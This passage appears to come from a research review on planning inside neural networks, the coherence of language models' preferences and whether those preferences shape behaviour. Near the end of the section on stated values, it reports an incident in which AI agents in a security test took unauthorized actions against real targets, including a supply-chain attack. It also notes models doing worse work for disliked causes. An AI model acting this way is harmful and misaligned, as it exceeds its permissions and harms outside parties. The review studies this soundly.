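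In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. The network keeps separate activations for each square. If it looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on the activations for h4, even though the rook only moves there after the knight is captured. The researchers tested this by replacing the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board. Across the puzzles, a swap in the tenth layer on the square of the player's second move, such as h4 here, was typically enough to cut a 50% chance of choosing the right first move to 13%. Swaps on most other squares had far less effect.

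They also found an attention head that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's. Deleting one number in this head, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, could cut the chance of the right move from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the later move 92% of the time in the trained network and 15% of the time in an untrained copy.

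These findings are from difficult puzzles chosen because they seemed to need look-ahead, and the network may play most positions by recognizing patterns. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network sometimes also evaluates alternative lines of play.

The network doesn't always play the right move after working it out. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers had settled on the solution and the last layers replaced it, usually with a quieter move. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, and in 97% of them the part of the network that estimates winning chances rated the abandoned move higher. Pushing the network away from its preference for safe play recovered 72% of the lost solutions. A plan can therefore exist and influence the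 output but still be overridden by a learned preference, such as one for safe play.

### Planning without a built-in world model

Jenner and colleagues note that this version of Leela was trained to imitate the results of an earlier version's searches, so it was copying a planner's conclusions. By contrast, the agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) learned to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by trial and error, without being given a planner to imitate, a model of the game or a search procedure.

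Bush and colleagues would call a box-pushing agent's behavior planning only if the agent formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. Using probes, they could predict, for each square of the board, which way the agent would later push a box off it. Put together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes switched from a short route that turned out to be blocked to a longer one. Its plans improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

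In levels with a short path and a long one, they then edited the agent's activations so that it would plan to walk the long way. The agent took the long path in up to 99% of attempts, compared with 28% for random edits of similar size. Edits meant to make it push a box the long way worked in up to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% for random edits.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a similar network and found that it stores its plans in particular groups of activations. Erasing what these groups carried over from one step to the next cut the share of levels solved by 58%. The weights that extend a route from square to square also encode how each action changes a position, so this network uses the same weights for planning and for part of its world model.

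This is the best evidence so far that training for results can produce planning and world modeling together. It is much weaker evidence about coherent preferences. The agent's goal is fixed, and it can't be given a different one, such as leaving the boxes where they are. Its "preferences" cover little beyond getting boxes onto targets, so there is little room for them to conflict.

Sokoban also rewards planning more directly than predicting text does, because the agent must continue from the position its mistakes create. During pretraining, a language model that wrongly predicts "a" still continues from the correct "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own output, may strengthen it. Their comparison of Qwen-3 models before and after post-training is inconclusive. The post-trained models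 were slightly worse at choosing "an" but much better at choosing "is".

### How far ahead does it reach?

In ordinary text, models don't plan very far ahead without writing the plan down. Ma and Rui found that probes could predict the next few tokens, but eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also reports a signal that fades quickly with distance, in a task where models generate random samples.

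*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) measured the limit in stronger models by having them find paths through networks of linked points without writing intermediate steps. Tiny transformers learned to handle three steps, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in the prompt. Strategies learned on problems of up to five steps also worked on problems of up to eight, so discovering a strategy seems to be harder for models than carrying it out.

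| System | Furthest planning found | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, 14 billion weights | The next word, occasionally a short phrase | Changing features |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | The end of a line of verse | Changing features |
| Leela's network | The seventh move, counting both sides | Swapping activations, and probes |
| Sokoban network | More than 10 steps | Reading activations |
| GPT-5.4 | Seven steps along a path | Correct answers only |

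These steps aren't the same size, so the table can't rank the systems. In Xu's test, GPT-5.4 managed only four more steps than tiny networks, which is a reason to expect slow growth. But the test covers a single pass through the network. A model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and each pass can use activations from earlier ones, so a plan could in principle build up over a long text without appearing in it.

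None of these studies examined the internals of the leading models of late 2026. The transcoder work covers models of up to 14 billion weights and the swapping experiments up to 70 billion, and outsiders can't run either on a model whose weights are secret. The methods also require researchers to know what to look for. A rhyme or a choice between "a" and "an" gives them a particular word to trace back from, but a model pursuing a hidden goal might never write a word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from broader actions instead, such as a refusal or a piece of advice, which few researchers have tried.

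## Do preferences become more coherent as models grow?

Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model can compare almost any two things, and its answers may or may not be consistent with one another. In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that more capable models give more consistent answers, consistent enough for a single utility function to describe them. Studies from 2026 confirm part of this but show that the result depends heavily on how one defines coherence.

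### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". In each prompt, they described two outcomes and told the model to reply with only "A" or "B" for the one it would prefer, a forced choice with no option to decline or declare a tie. They usually ran each prompt ten times and averaged the results over both orders of the two options. Since 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, they sampled only some, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or that they had rarely compared.

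They then fitted a model of noisy choice that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome o has a utility that varies from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(o) and standard deviation σ(o). The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The function Φ turns the result into a probability, which is 0.5 at zero and about 0.84 at one. If a car has a mean of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should pick the car about 92% of the time. The means put all the outcomes in a single ranking, which researchers can test by predicting choices left out of the fit. Some later work simplifies the formula. For example, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) gives every outcome the same standard deviation.

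### What rose with capability

The study covered 23 chat models released by the end of 2024 and measured their capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More capable models were more decisive, meaning their choice rates were further from 50%, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.

Larger models' choices also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. But this trend isn't independent of the first. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C and picks the higher-ranked option 60% of the time in each pair. Three sampled choices would then form a cycle 24% of the time. With the same ranking, a model that picked the higher-ranked option 99% of the time would produce a cycle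 1% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility a model seemed to give a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its possible results. The two were closer in more capable models, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For instance, a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election should have a utility equal to the average of the utilities of the candidates who might win, weighted by their chances. The closer match could come from more coherent preferences or from a better world model, because a model that misjudges the candidates' chances will fail the test however coherent its preferences are.

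To test whether models value means for the sake of ends, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two results. Suppose hard work leads to a promotion 70% of the time and coasting 20%. If a model values the promotion at 10 and no promotion at 0, it should value hard work at 7 and coasting at 2. More capable models fitted this pattern better. The fit was poor with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. This is some evidence that the values follow real causes and effects, though a model that had only learned from its training text that people approve of hard work might give similar answers.

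A linear probe could predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations, and it did so better in larger models. This doesn't show that the models use that information when they choose between outcomes.

Coherent preferences can also be alarming. The fitted utilities imply trade-offs that a model may deny when asked about them directly. For example, GPT-4o's utilities implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States.

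Utility functions still fit the choices of newer models well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices across seven recent models. The fit was about as good for Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model whose name gives its size, as for the others, so this measure may no longer distinguish small models from large ones.

### What averaging over order hides

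Some models tend to pick the first option, or the second, regardless of content. If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders gives each option a choice rate of 50%, and the model counts as indifferent in the utility fit.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that answers "A" in both orders is expressing indifference. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and always chose the car when it was $1,000, so it did respond to the options when their values were further apart. Averaging over order also made the utilities predict choices better in many models. However, averaging would improve the predictions whether "always A" expresses indifference or is a bias that determines the answer when two options are close.

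The example also doesn't separate indifference from the preferential gaps Thornley describes. A model that was indifferent at $3,000 should take $3,100 over the car, while a model with a gap might keep answering "A". A jump to $10,000 is too big to distinguish the two. Forced choice measures decisiveness, which is related to completeness but distinct from it.

Averaging over the order of the options can also hide contradictions. Suppose a model always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A when the options are in one order, and always prefers the reverse when they are in the other. Both sets of choices are cycles, but every average is 50%, which looks like consistent indifference.

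### When the model has to do what it picks

All the choices so far are stated preferences about hypothetical outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from 10 providers choose between two tasks and then start the one they had picked. One experiment used 900 pairs of Quora-style questions. Another used 720 pairs of tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of real occupational work. The researchers cut the GDPval answers off after 300 tokens, but the models could not have known that when they chose.

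The models had clear and fairly similar preferences. They favored explaining concepts over recommending products, and scientific and technical work over real estate. Nearly all of them most preferred questions the researchers had written to elicit the kind of essay models produce when told to write about anything. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. In a third experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, and this gap was wider in more capable models.

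Coherence also rose with capability. On the Quora questions, models' scores on a general capability index correlated at −0.67 with the logarithm of their cycle rates. After removing the effect of position, Wang and colleagues found that preference strength rose with capability on both sets of tasks, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.55.

The cycle counts were not corrected for the order in which options were presented. That order was random, so a model that always picked the first option would produce as many cycles as one that flipped coins. Some models had very large position biases. On GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favored the first option by odds of 257 to 1. Models that reasoned before answering had much smaller biases. Their average bias on GDPval corresponds to picking the favored position about 64% of the time when the tasks are equally attractive, compared with about 92% for models that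 didn't reason.

Without the six most biased models, the Quora correlation was −0.60. Without the seven most biased, the GDPval correlation was −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with only 13 models left. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because, they argue, cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable if the worry is that someone could exploit the model with a series of trades. The choice is less reasonable if the results are meant to show that capable models acquire a richer set of values, because some of the improvement comes from models no longer being swayed by which option comes first.

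### One noisy ranking or several?

Even without cycles, choice rates can be too irregular for one ranking to explain. Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. The majority choices give the ranking A, B, C. But under that ranking, A's lead over C should be the largest of the three, so the model should pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

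This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. If A is chosen over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then the rate for A over C must be at least as high as both of those rates. It holds if one ranking underlies the choices and the noise is the same for every item.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared jokes, city populations, isotope half-lives, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Their choices broke the condition more often than sampling noise could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and option order fixed. The average shortfall beyond chance ranged from almost nothing for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

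They propose that a model contains several internally consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. In the example above, the model might use A > B > C 60% of the time, C > A > B 20%, B > C > A 10%, and C > B > A 10%. These shares reproduce all three choice rates exactly.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single noisy ranking can explain the choices, but their test assumes that every outcome is equally noisy. The formula of Mazeika and colleagues allows a different standard deviation for each outcome, so a single ranking can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A, B and C have means of 1, 0 and −0.5, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. A then beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 57% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 92% of the time, but A does so only 69% of the time because C's value varies so much.

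Unequal noise can't explain every set of choices, though. The formula still implies a weaker condition, moderate stochastic transitivity, under which A must beat C at least as often as the lower of the rates at which A beats B and B beats C. This follows because A's average lead over C is the sum of the other two leads, while the noise in that comparison, √(σ²(A) + σ²(C)), is never more than the sum of the noise in the other two. With rates of 80% and 70%, A would have to beat C at least 70% of the time, so a rate of 60% rules out this formula too.

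| A over B, B over C, A over C | Majority choices form a ranking | One ranking, equal noise | One ranking, unequal noise | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.70, 0.91 | Yes | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 0.92, 0.57, 0.69 | Yes | Fails | Fits | Fits |
| 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.40 | No | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.97 | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

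Rejecting equal noise therefore doesn't refute the utility fits of Mazeika and colleagues. A fairer test would check the moderate condition on the same data. Some of the choices do seem inconsistent with any single ranking. GPT-OSS 20B would usually sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Mixtures of rankings also predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking in most cases, though this comparison again assumed equal noise for the single ranking.

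Several rankings needn't mean several sets of values, because the models also broke the condition on factual questions, which have right answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to place Denver third among 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which reflects confusion about Denver. Newer and larger models also show no clear tendency to settle on one ranking. Gemma 4 31B had one ranking for the car dilemmas and about three for jokes, while the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B had about two for the dilemmas and one for jokes.

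### Rankings that depend on the order of the options

A mixture of rankings doesn't describe most moral choices well either. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to pick the worse of two wrongs. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. Each model saw six sets of examples, ranging from severe to mild, in two orders of presentation, which makes 60 sets of choices in total. The researchers read the choice rates directly from the probabilities each model gave its possible first tokens, so they didn't need repeated samples.

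In 60% of the sets, the majority choices formed a ranking. Only eight sets (13%) had a ranking that the model followed at least 90% of the time in every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of rankings could explain the choices in 22% of the sets.

The choices are more coherent than these figures suggest. Each set contains 21 choices, and coin flips would form a ranking in only about one set in 400, so 60% is far above chance. The mixture test is also strict. Choosing A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% of the time and A over C 97% of the time is enough to fail it. Still, the Thurstone formula can't exactly fit at least 78% of these sets. Every draw of utilities puts the items in some order, so the formula is itself a mixture of rankings, and no mixture of rankings can explain the choices in those sets.

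The instability across option orders is harder to excuse. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Even two neighboring principles swapping places counts as a change, but some changes were far larger. In one of Grok's sets, physical care fell from first place to second-last. Position bias alone could produce a shift like this if the prompts always listed the principles in the same sequence.

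When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over severity and order, four of the five models had a neat ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 separate sets did. The researchers call this an artifact of averaging. It might equally be a real tendency that shows up once irrelevant influences cancel out, just as averaging many noisy thermometers can give an accurate temperature. But the average is a poor guide to the answer a user sees, which comes from one prompt in one order.

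All five models ran without reasoning because the method requires the first token to be the answer. Position biases are much smaller in models that reason, so the results might have been better with reasoning.

### Do the preferences carry over to new questions?

A utility function that fits a model's preferences over one list of outcomes may be little help in predicting its preferences over other outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the list of Mazeika and colleagues and wrote better and worse versions of each. For a new drug, the versions might range from slightly easing symptoms to curing the disease. A model that prefers the original outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version to that alternative.

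The final test had 100 such ladders, each with seven steps, and compared every step with 30 other outcomes. A ladder passed against one of those outcomes if the model chose each step over that outcome at least as often as it chose any worse step. The table shows the pass rate, in percent, for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

| Version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
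| Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| Standard | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Reasoning helped at every size, and the smallest version with reasoning beat the largest without it. The largest version did worse than the middle one both with and without reasoning, so coherence did not rise steadily with size. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make the small models more coherent.

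The test is strict because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six upward steps had an independent 5% chance of a dip, only about 74% of ladders would pass. The test is also too lenient in one respect, because a model that always answered "A" would choose every version exactly half the time, and a flat line passes. The scores are therefore an imperfect measure of coherence, and three versions of one model are too few to establish a trend. But the scores do show that coherence isn't guaranteed to rise with capability once the questions go beyond a fixed list.

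A model could rank options consistently but be inconsistent about how much better one is than another, so amounts need a separate test. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues at Cornell University gave six models a description of a person's tastes and had them estimate what that person would pay. These judgments concern someone else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about the models' own.

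Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay at most $300 for one flight and $350 for another. If both flights cost the same, the second could become $50 more expensive before the person stopped preferring it. Ford and colleagues asked the models for both maximum prices and price differences like these, then looked for dollar values that fit all the answers. None of the models was consistent throughout. The typical remaining error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. In up to an eighth of comparisons, depending on the model, a model's two types of answer clearly implied opposite preferences.

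Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 had the smallest errors for hotels, 19% to 20%. But for flights, the older open model GPT-OSS 120B was more consistent than two of those three. People's estimates of what they would pay also change with the wording of the question, and the study didn't measure whether people would have done better.

### Which kinds of coherence rise?

| Kind of coherence | Change with capability | Main evidence |
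|---|---|---|
| Decisive choices | Rises | Mazeika and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| Few cycles | Rises, partly because position bias falls | Mazeika and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| Gambles and means valued by their likely results | Rose among models up to 2024, perhaps because of better world models | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Choice rates that fit one ranking | No clear trend | Chawla and colleagues |
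| The same ranking in both orders | Best in GPT-5.2, but only five models tested | Wasson and colleagues |
| Preferences that extend to better and worse versions | No steady rise within one family; improves with reasoning | Ajayi and colleagues |
| Consistent amounts | No clear trend | Ford and colleagues |

The evidence suggests that more capable models tend to rank a broad range of outcomes fairly decisively, but it doesn't show that they come to behave like expected utility maximizers, whose choices fit one utility function whatever the question. Preference cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, become rare mainly when a model has clear favorites. Even then, its choices between options it ranks closely can still depend on the order in which they are listed.

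The most capable models in these comparisons mostly reason before they answer, and reasoning seems to reduce position bias and improve coherence at a given size. The apparent effect of capability may therefore come partly from giving the model time to compare the options. Wang and colleagues also had no access to base models, and Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models, so neither study shows whether the ranking comes from pretraining or post-training.

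## Do measured preferences guide what models do?

People who prefer a holiday in Rome to one in Oslo will usually try harder to win the trip to Rome. Language models also rank outcomes fairly consistently, but most of the evidence for this comes from their answers to hypothetical questions. A model could answer such questions consistently even if its ranking didn't affect anything else it did.

### Asking in another way

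The best-known evidence that fitted utilities guide decisions comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who had models choose between pairs of options and then asked them open questions. One question was which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire if it could save only one. The researchers checked whether the model's free-form answer named the option with the highest utility. More capable models named it more often, and the largest did so over 60% of the time.

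A bias toward option "A" can't produce this result, because the open questions list no options. Some of the misses may not count against the result, since a model with two favorites of almost equal utility could name either. But the two tests use nearly the same question, and the answers have no consequences. A model could name the same painting both times because it had learned from its training text that critics admire that painting most. The rankings stay similar when the format changes, but this is weak evidence that they affect behavior in other situations.

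In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in separate conversations. They tested five unnamed leading models on 72 possible recipients of donations. They first asked each model which recipient it preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs, and ranked the recipients from its answers. In new conversations, a user asked which of two recipients to support. The ranking implied by the model's advice closely matched the first ranking, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

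Asking a model which recipient it prefers is still similar to asking it which one a user should support. The refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Models often declined to give advice, and the researchers counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. But preferences might not directly cause these refusals, since controversy could both lower a recipient's rank and make a model more cautious about discussing it.

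### Does a preferred outcome make a model try harder?

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, a June 2026 study by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, tested whether models do better work when doing so would bring about an outcome they prefer. The seven models included DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, but not the strongest models of the time, which would have cost too much to test. The outcomes involved saving people of various religions or nationalities, saving animals, or enacting policies. The researchers ranked the outcomes separately for each model, using the closely fitting utilities described earlier.

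They then gave each model writing tasks: persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For example, the best essay on replacing street parking with bike lanes might save 60 giant pandas. The model did each task twice, with prompts that differed only in the outcome, which came once from the top third of the model's own ranking and once from the bottom third.

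Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing what the sponsor had promised. Each combination of model, task and type of outcome had 75 comparisons, for a total of 8,400. More than half were ties. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference.

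This result alone would mean little, because the models might already have been writing as well as they could, or the judges might have been unable to recognize better work. As controls, Zhou and Ackerman tested other changes to the prompt with the same tasks and judges.

| Change to the prompt | Average win rate, without ties |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
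| An added instruction to try as hard as possible | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" instead of "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

In the effort test, both prompts promised funding for a children's hospital, and one also demanded the model's best work. That demand clearly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a preferred outcome did not clearly improve it in any. The models therefore had room to improve, and the judges could detect improvement. The confidence interval for preferred outcomes allows for an effect of at most about 4 percentage points, compared with 27 for the instruction to try hard.

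The harmful causes included research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups. Some models refused to write anything, and the researchers removed these refusals. The remaining texts were worse on average than texts written for no cause, so a promise in this format can affect the quality of a model's work.

This control also complicates the main conclusion. A model would presumably rank such weapons near the bottom of any list, so if its preferences did motivate it, we would expect its writing to be worse. The main test seldom offered anything so bad. In three of the four types of outcome, even the low-ranked option saved a life, such as a jellyfish's.

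Policies were different, because the low-ranked ones included a total ban on abortion. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same study, reports an effect among the pairs with the largest gaps in utility. The effect came entirely from policies and seemed to reflect worse work for disliked policies, not better work for favored ones. Across all the pairs, a larger gap didn't reliably raise the win rate. Models may therefore do worse work for outcomes they strongly dislike, even if they don't do better work for outcomes they prefer.

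Slama and colleagues also found little connection between preferences and performance. They had models answer yes-or-no questions about short passages after a user told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. The differences were tiny, with one model's accuracy rising from 88.9% for the recipients it liked least to 89.5% for its favorites.

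On harder tasks, in which models used software tools, preferences had no detectable effect. But this test covered only each model's five favorite and five least favorite recipients, with five runs per task, so it would probably have missed an effect of less than a percentage point.

Tests with right answers may also be a poor way to detect extra effort. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, even a strongly worded demand for a model's best work did not raise scores on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks. If models already do their best on such questions, no incentive can raise their scores, although a cause they dislike could still lower them.

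### Stated values and actual decisions

Preferences might influence which option a model chooses even if they don't affect how hard it works. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that found substantial differences between models' stated values or preferences and their choices. Such differences can be misleading if the question a model is asked is much broader than the behavior its answer is compared with. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that earlier research on models' self-reports relied on broad personality traits, which predict specific behavior only weakly even in people.

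Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, avoid this problem by asking models about the same decisions they have to make. Their tests used four medical problems, such as diagnosing diabetes. Given facts about a patient, a model estimated the probability p that the patient had the disease. Separately, it chose whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. If a false alarm costs F, a missed disease costs M and deferring costs D, the expected costs are:

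- Diagnose the disease: (1 − p) × F
- Rule it out: p × M
- Defer: D

Suppose F is 1, M is 4 and D is 0.5. A model that minimized expected loss would rule the disease out when p was below 12.5%, diagnose it when p was above 50%, and defer in between. If the same model's written answers rated missing a disease as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, they would describe a different policy, which would rule the disease out only when p was below 2.5%.

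Yamin and colleagues asked the models what costs they would use, then worked out which costs best explained the models' decisions. The table shows the percentage of decisions that each set of costs predicted correctly.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 |
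| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 |

All four models said a missed disease was worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. The comparison favors the costs inferred from their decisions, however, because the researchers seem to have tested those costs on the same decisions. Some models also deferred nearly every time in some problems, which makes their decisions easy to predict. For Llama, the gap between stated and inferred costs almost disappeared when the researchers asked about costs for a specific patient.

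The inferred costs weren't stable either. When the prompt included the model's own earlier estimate of p, the model deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly. Seeing the estimate should affect the decision only by changing p, so a model with settled priorities would have kept the same costs. The inferred costs therefore describe how a model decides when given a certain type of prompt, and may not describe a lasting trade-off.

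Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found a large difference between two types of choice. They gave three open models, each with about 30 billion weights, 15 tests based largely on standard ones from economics and psychology, such as dividing money with a partner. The models then played three games in which their own interests could conflict with their partner's or with the environment. Part of the fitted utility function valued money as

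(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff

In the standard tests, a was about one half for all three models, so they would give up 3 tokens to let a partner gain 4. In the games, a was close to zero, so they wouldn't make that trade, and they also gave less weight to the environment. Long-term strategy can't explain the difference, because it persisted in the last round, when the players had no future moves. The models' own payoffs in that round were higher than their answers in the standard tests predicted.

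Some fairly general tendencies still seem to guide the models in games, although the standard tests didn't measure them well. In another experiment, the researchers told the models what to value, for example only a partner's payoff or only the environment, and the models broadly complied. The preferences and habits inferred from one game then helped predict choices in the others, usually at least as accurately as assuming that the model pursued its instructed values perfectly. The standard tests may have missed these tendencies because a game prompts a model to play for its own score, while a question about sharing prompts it to be generous.

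A gap between a model's judgments and its actions could have serious consequences. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. In October, it published an analysis of why one model, Claude Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which targets software other people rely on. If a model could judge such an attack harmful when asked and still carry it out during a task, its answers about harm would be a poor guide to its actions.

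### Weak motives or unconvincing promises?

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that paired choices don't identify desires of the kind that motivate people and animals. The models may instead have had no reason to believe the promises in the experiment, or no reason to act on them.

A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggested that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that harmful causes had changed the models' work in exactly the same format, and that when the models reasoned in writing, they took the promise at face value much more often than they expressed suspicion. The written reasoning is more convincing evidence than the effect of harmful causes, because training a model not to help with weapons might make it write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, even if it doesn't believe anyone will fund them.

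A model that believed the promise might still have had no reason to try harder. Developers train models to do each task well whatever the cause, so a model may never learn to save its best work for causes it prefers. The instruction to try hard asks directly for better writing, so it shows that the models could improve and tests whether they follow instructions. It doesn't test whether an attractive outcome can motivate them. Zhou and Ackerman didn't find any outcome that reliably made the models write better, but they didn't test people on the same tasks, and a professional translator might do equally careful work whichever cause received the fee.

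Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for their weak results on task performance. Training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences when a user needs a correct answer. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to act as goals. Both explanations fit the finding that preferences affected donation advice, where the user left the choice open, much more than they affected reading comprehension, where there was a right answer.

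The explanations have different implications for safety. If helpfulness training is suppressing the preferences, they could have more influence in ambiguous situations or in models with less of that training. If the preferences are only learned associations, they may never influence behavior much, although Slama and colleagues allow that the effects could grow with model size.

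## How fully do models use their abilities toward a goal?

Even if a model's own preferences rarely affect its work, it may use more or less of its ability on the goals users give it. We can't tell how much from its score alone. A student who gets 60% on an exam may have done as well as they could, or they may have been able to get 90% but left early. To tell which, we would need to measure the student's ability separately.

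Everitt and colleagues turned their definition of goal-directedness into a formula that includes such a measurement:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (attainable − random)

Here "actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the average result of random choices, and "attainable" is the best average result the model's measured abilities would allow.

Suppose a model has five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Two random blocks make a tower of 15.0 cm on average, while a builder who knew every height exactly would average 17.5 cm. If the model measures well enough to reach 17.0 cm but actually reaches 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.6, because it gained 1.2 cm over random choice and could have gained 2.0 cm. The gap between 17.0 and 17.5 cm doesn't lower the score, because the model can't measure well enough to close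 it.

### Building towers from blocks

In the experiments, the model didn't know the blocks' heights at first. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. If a model measured an 8 cm block and a 9 cm block once each, it would pick the wrong one as taller about 20% of the time. Averaging ten measurements of each block would reduce that to less than 1%.

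To find the attainable result, the researchers gave each model a separate task, estimating the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. Each simulation took the true block heights from a real run, added a recorded error to each, and stacked the two blocks with the largest estimated heights. The average height of these towers is what the model could have achieved if it had measured as carefully as it did in the separate task.

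Three other tasks used the same method with more abilities.

| Task | What the model must do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
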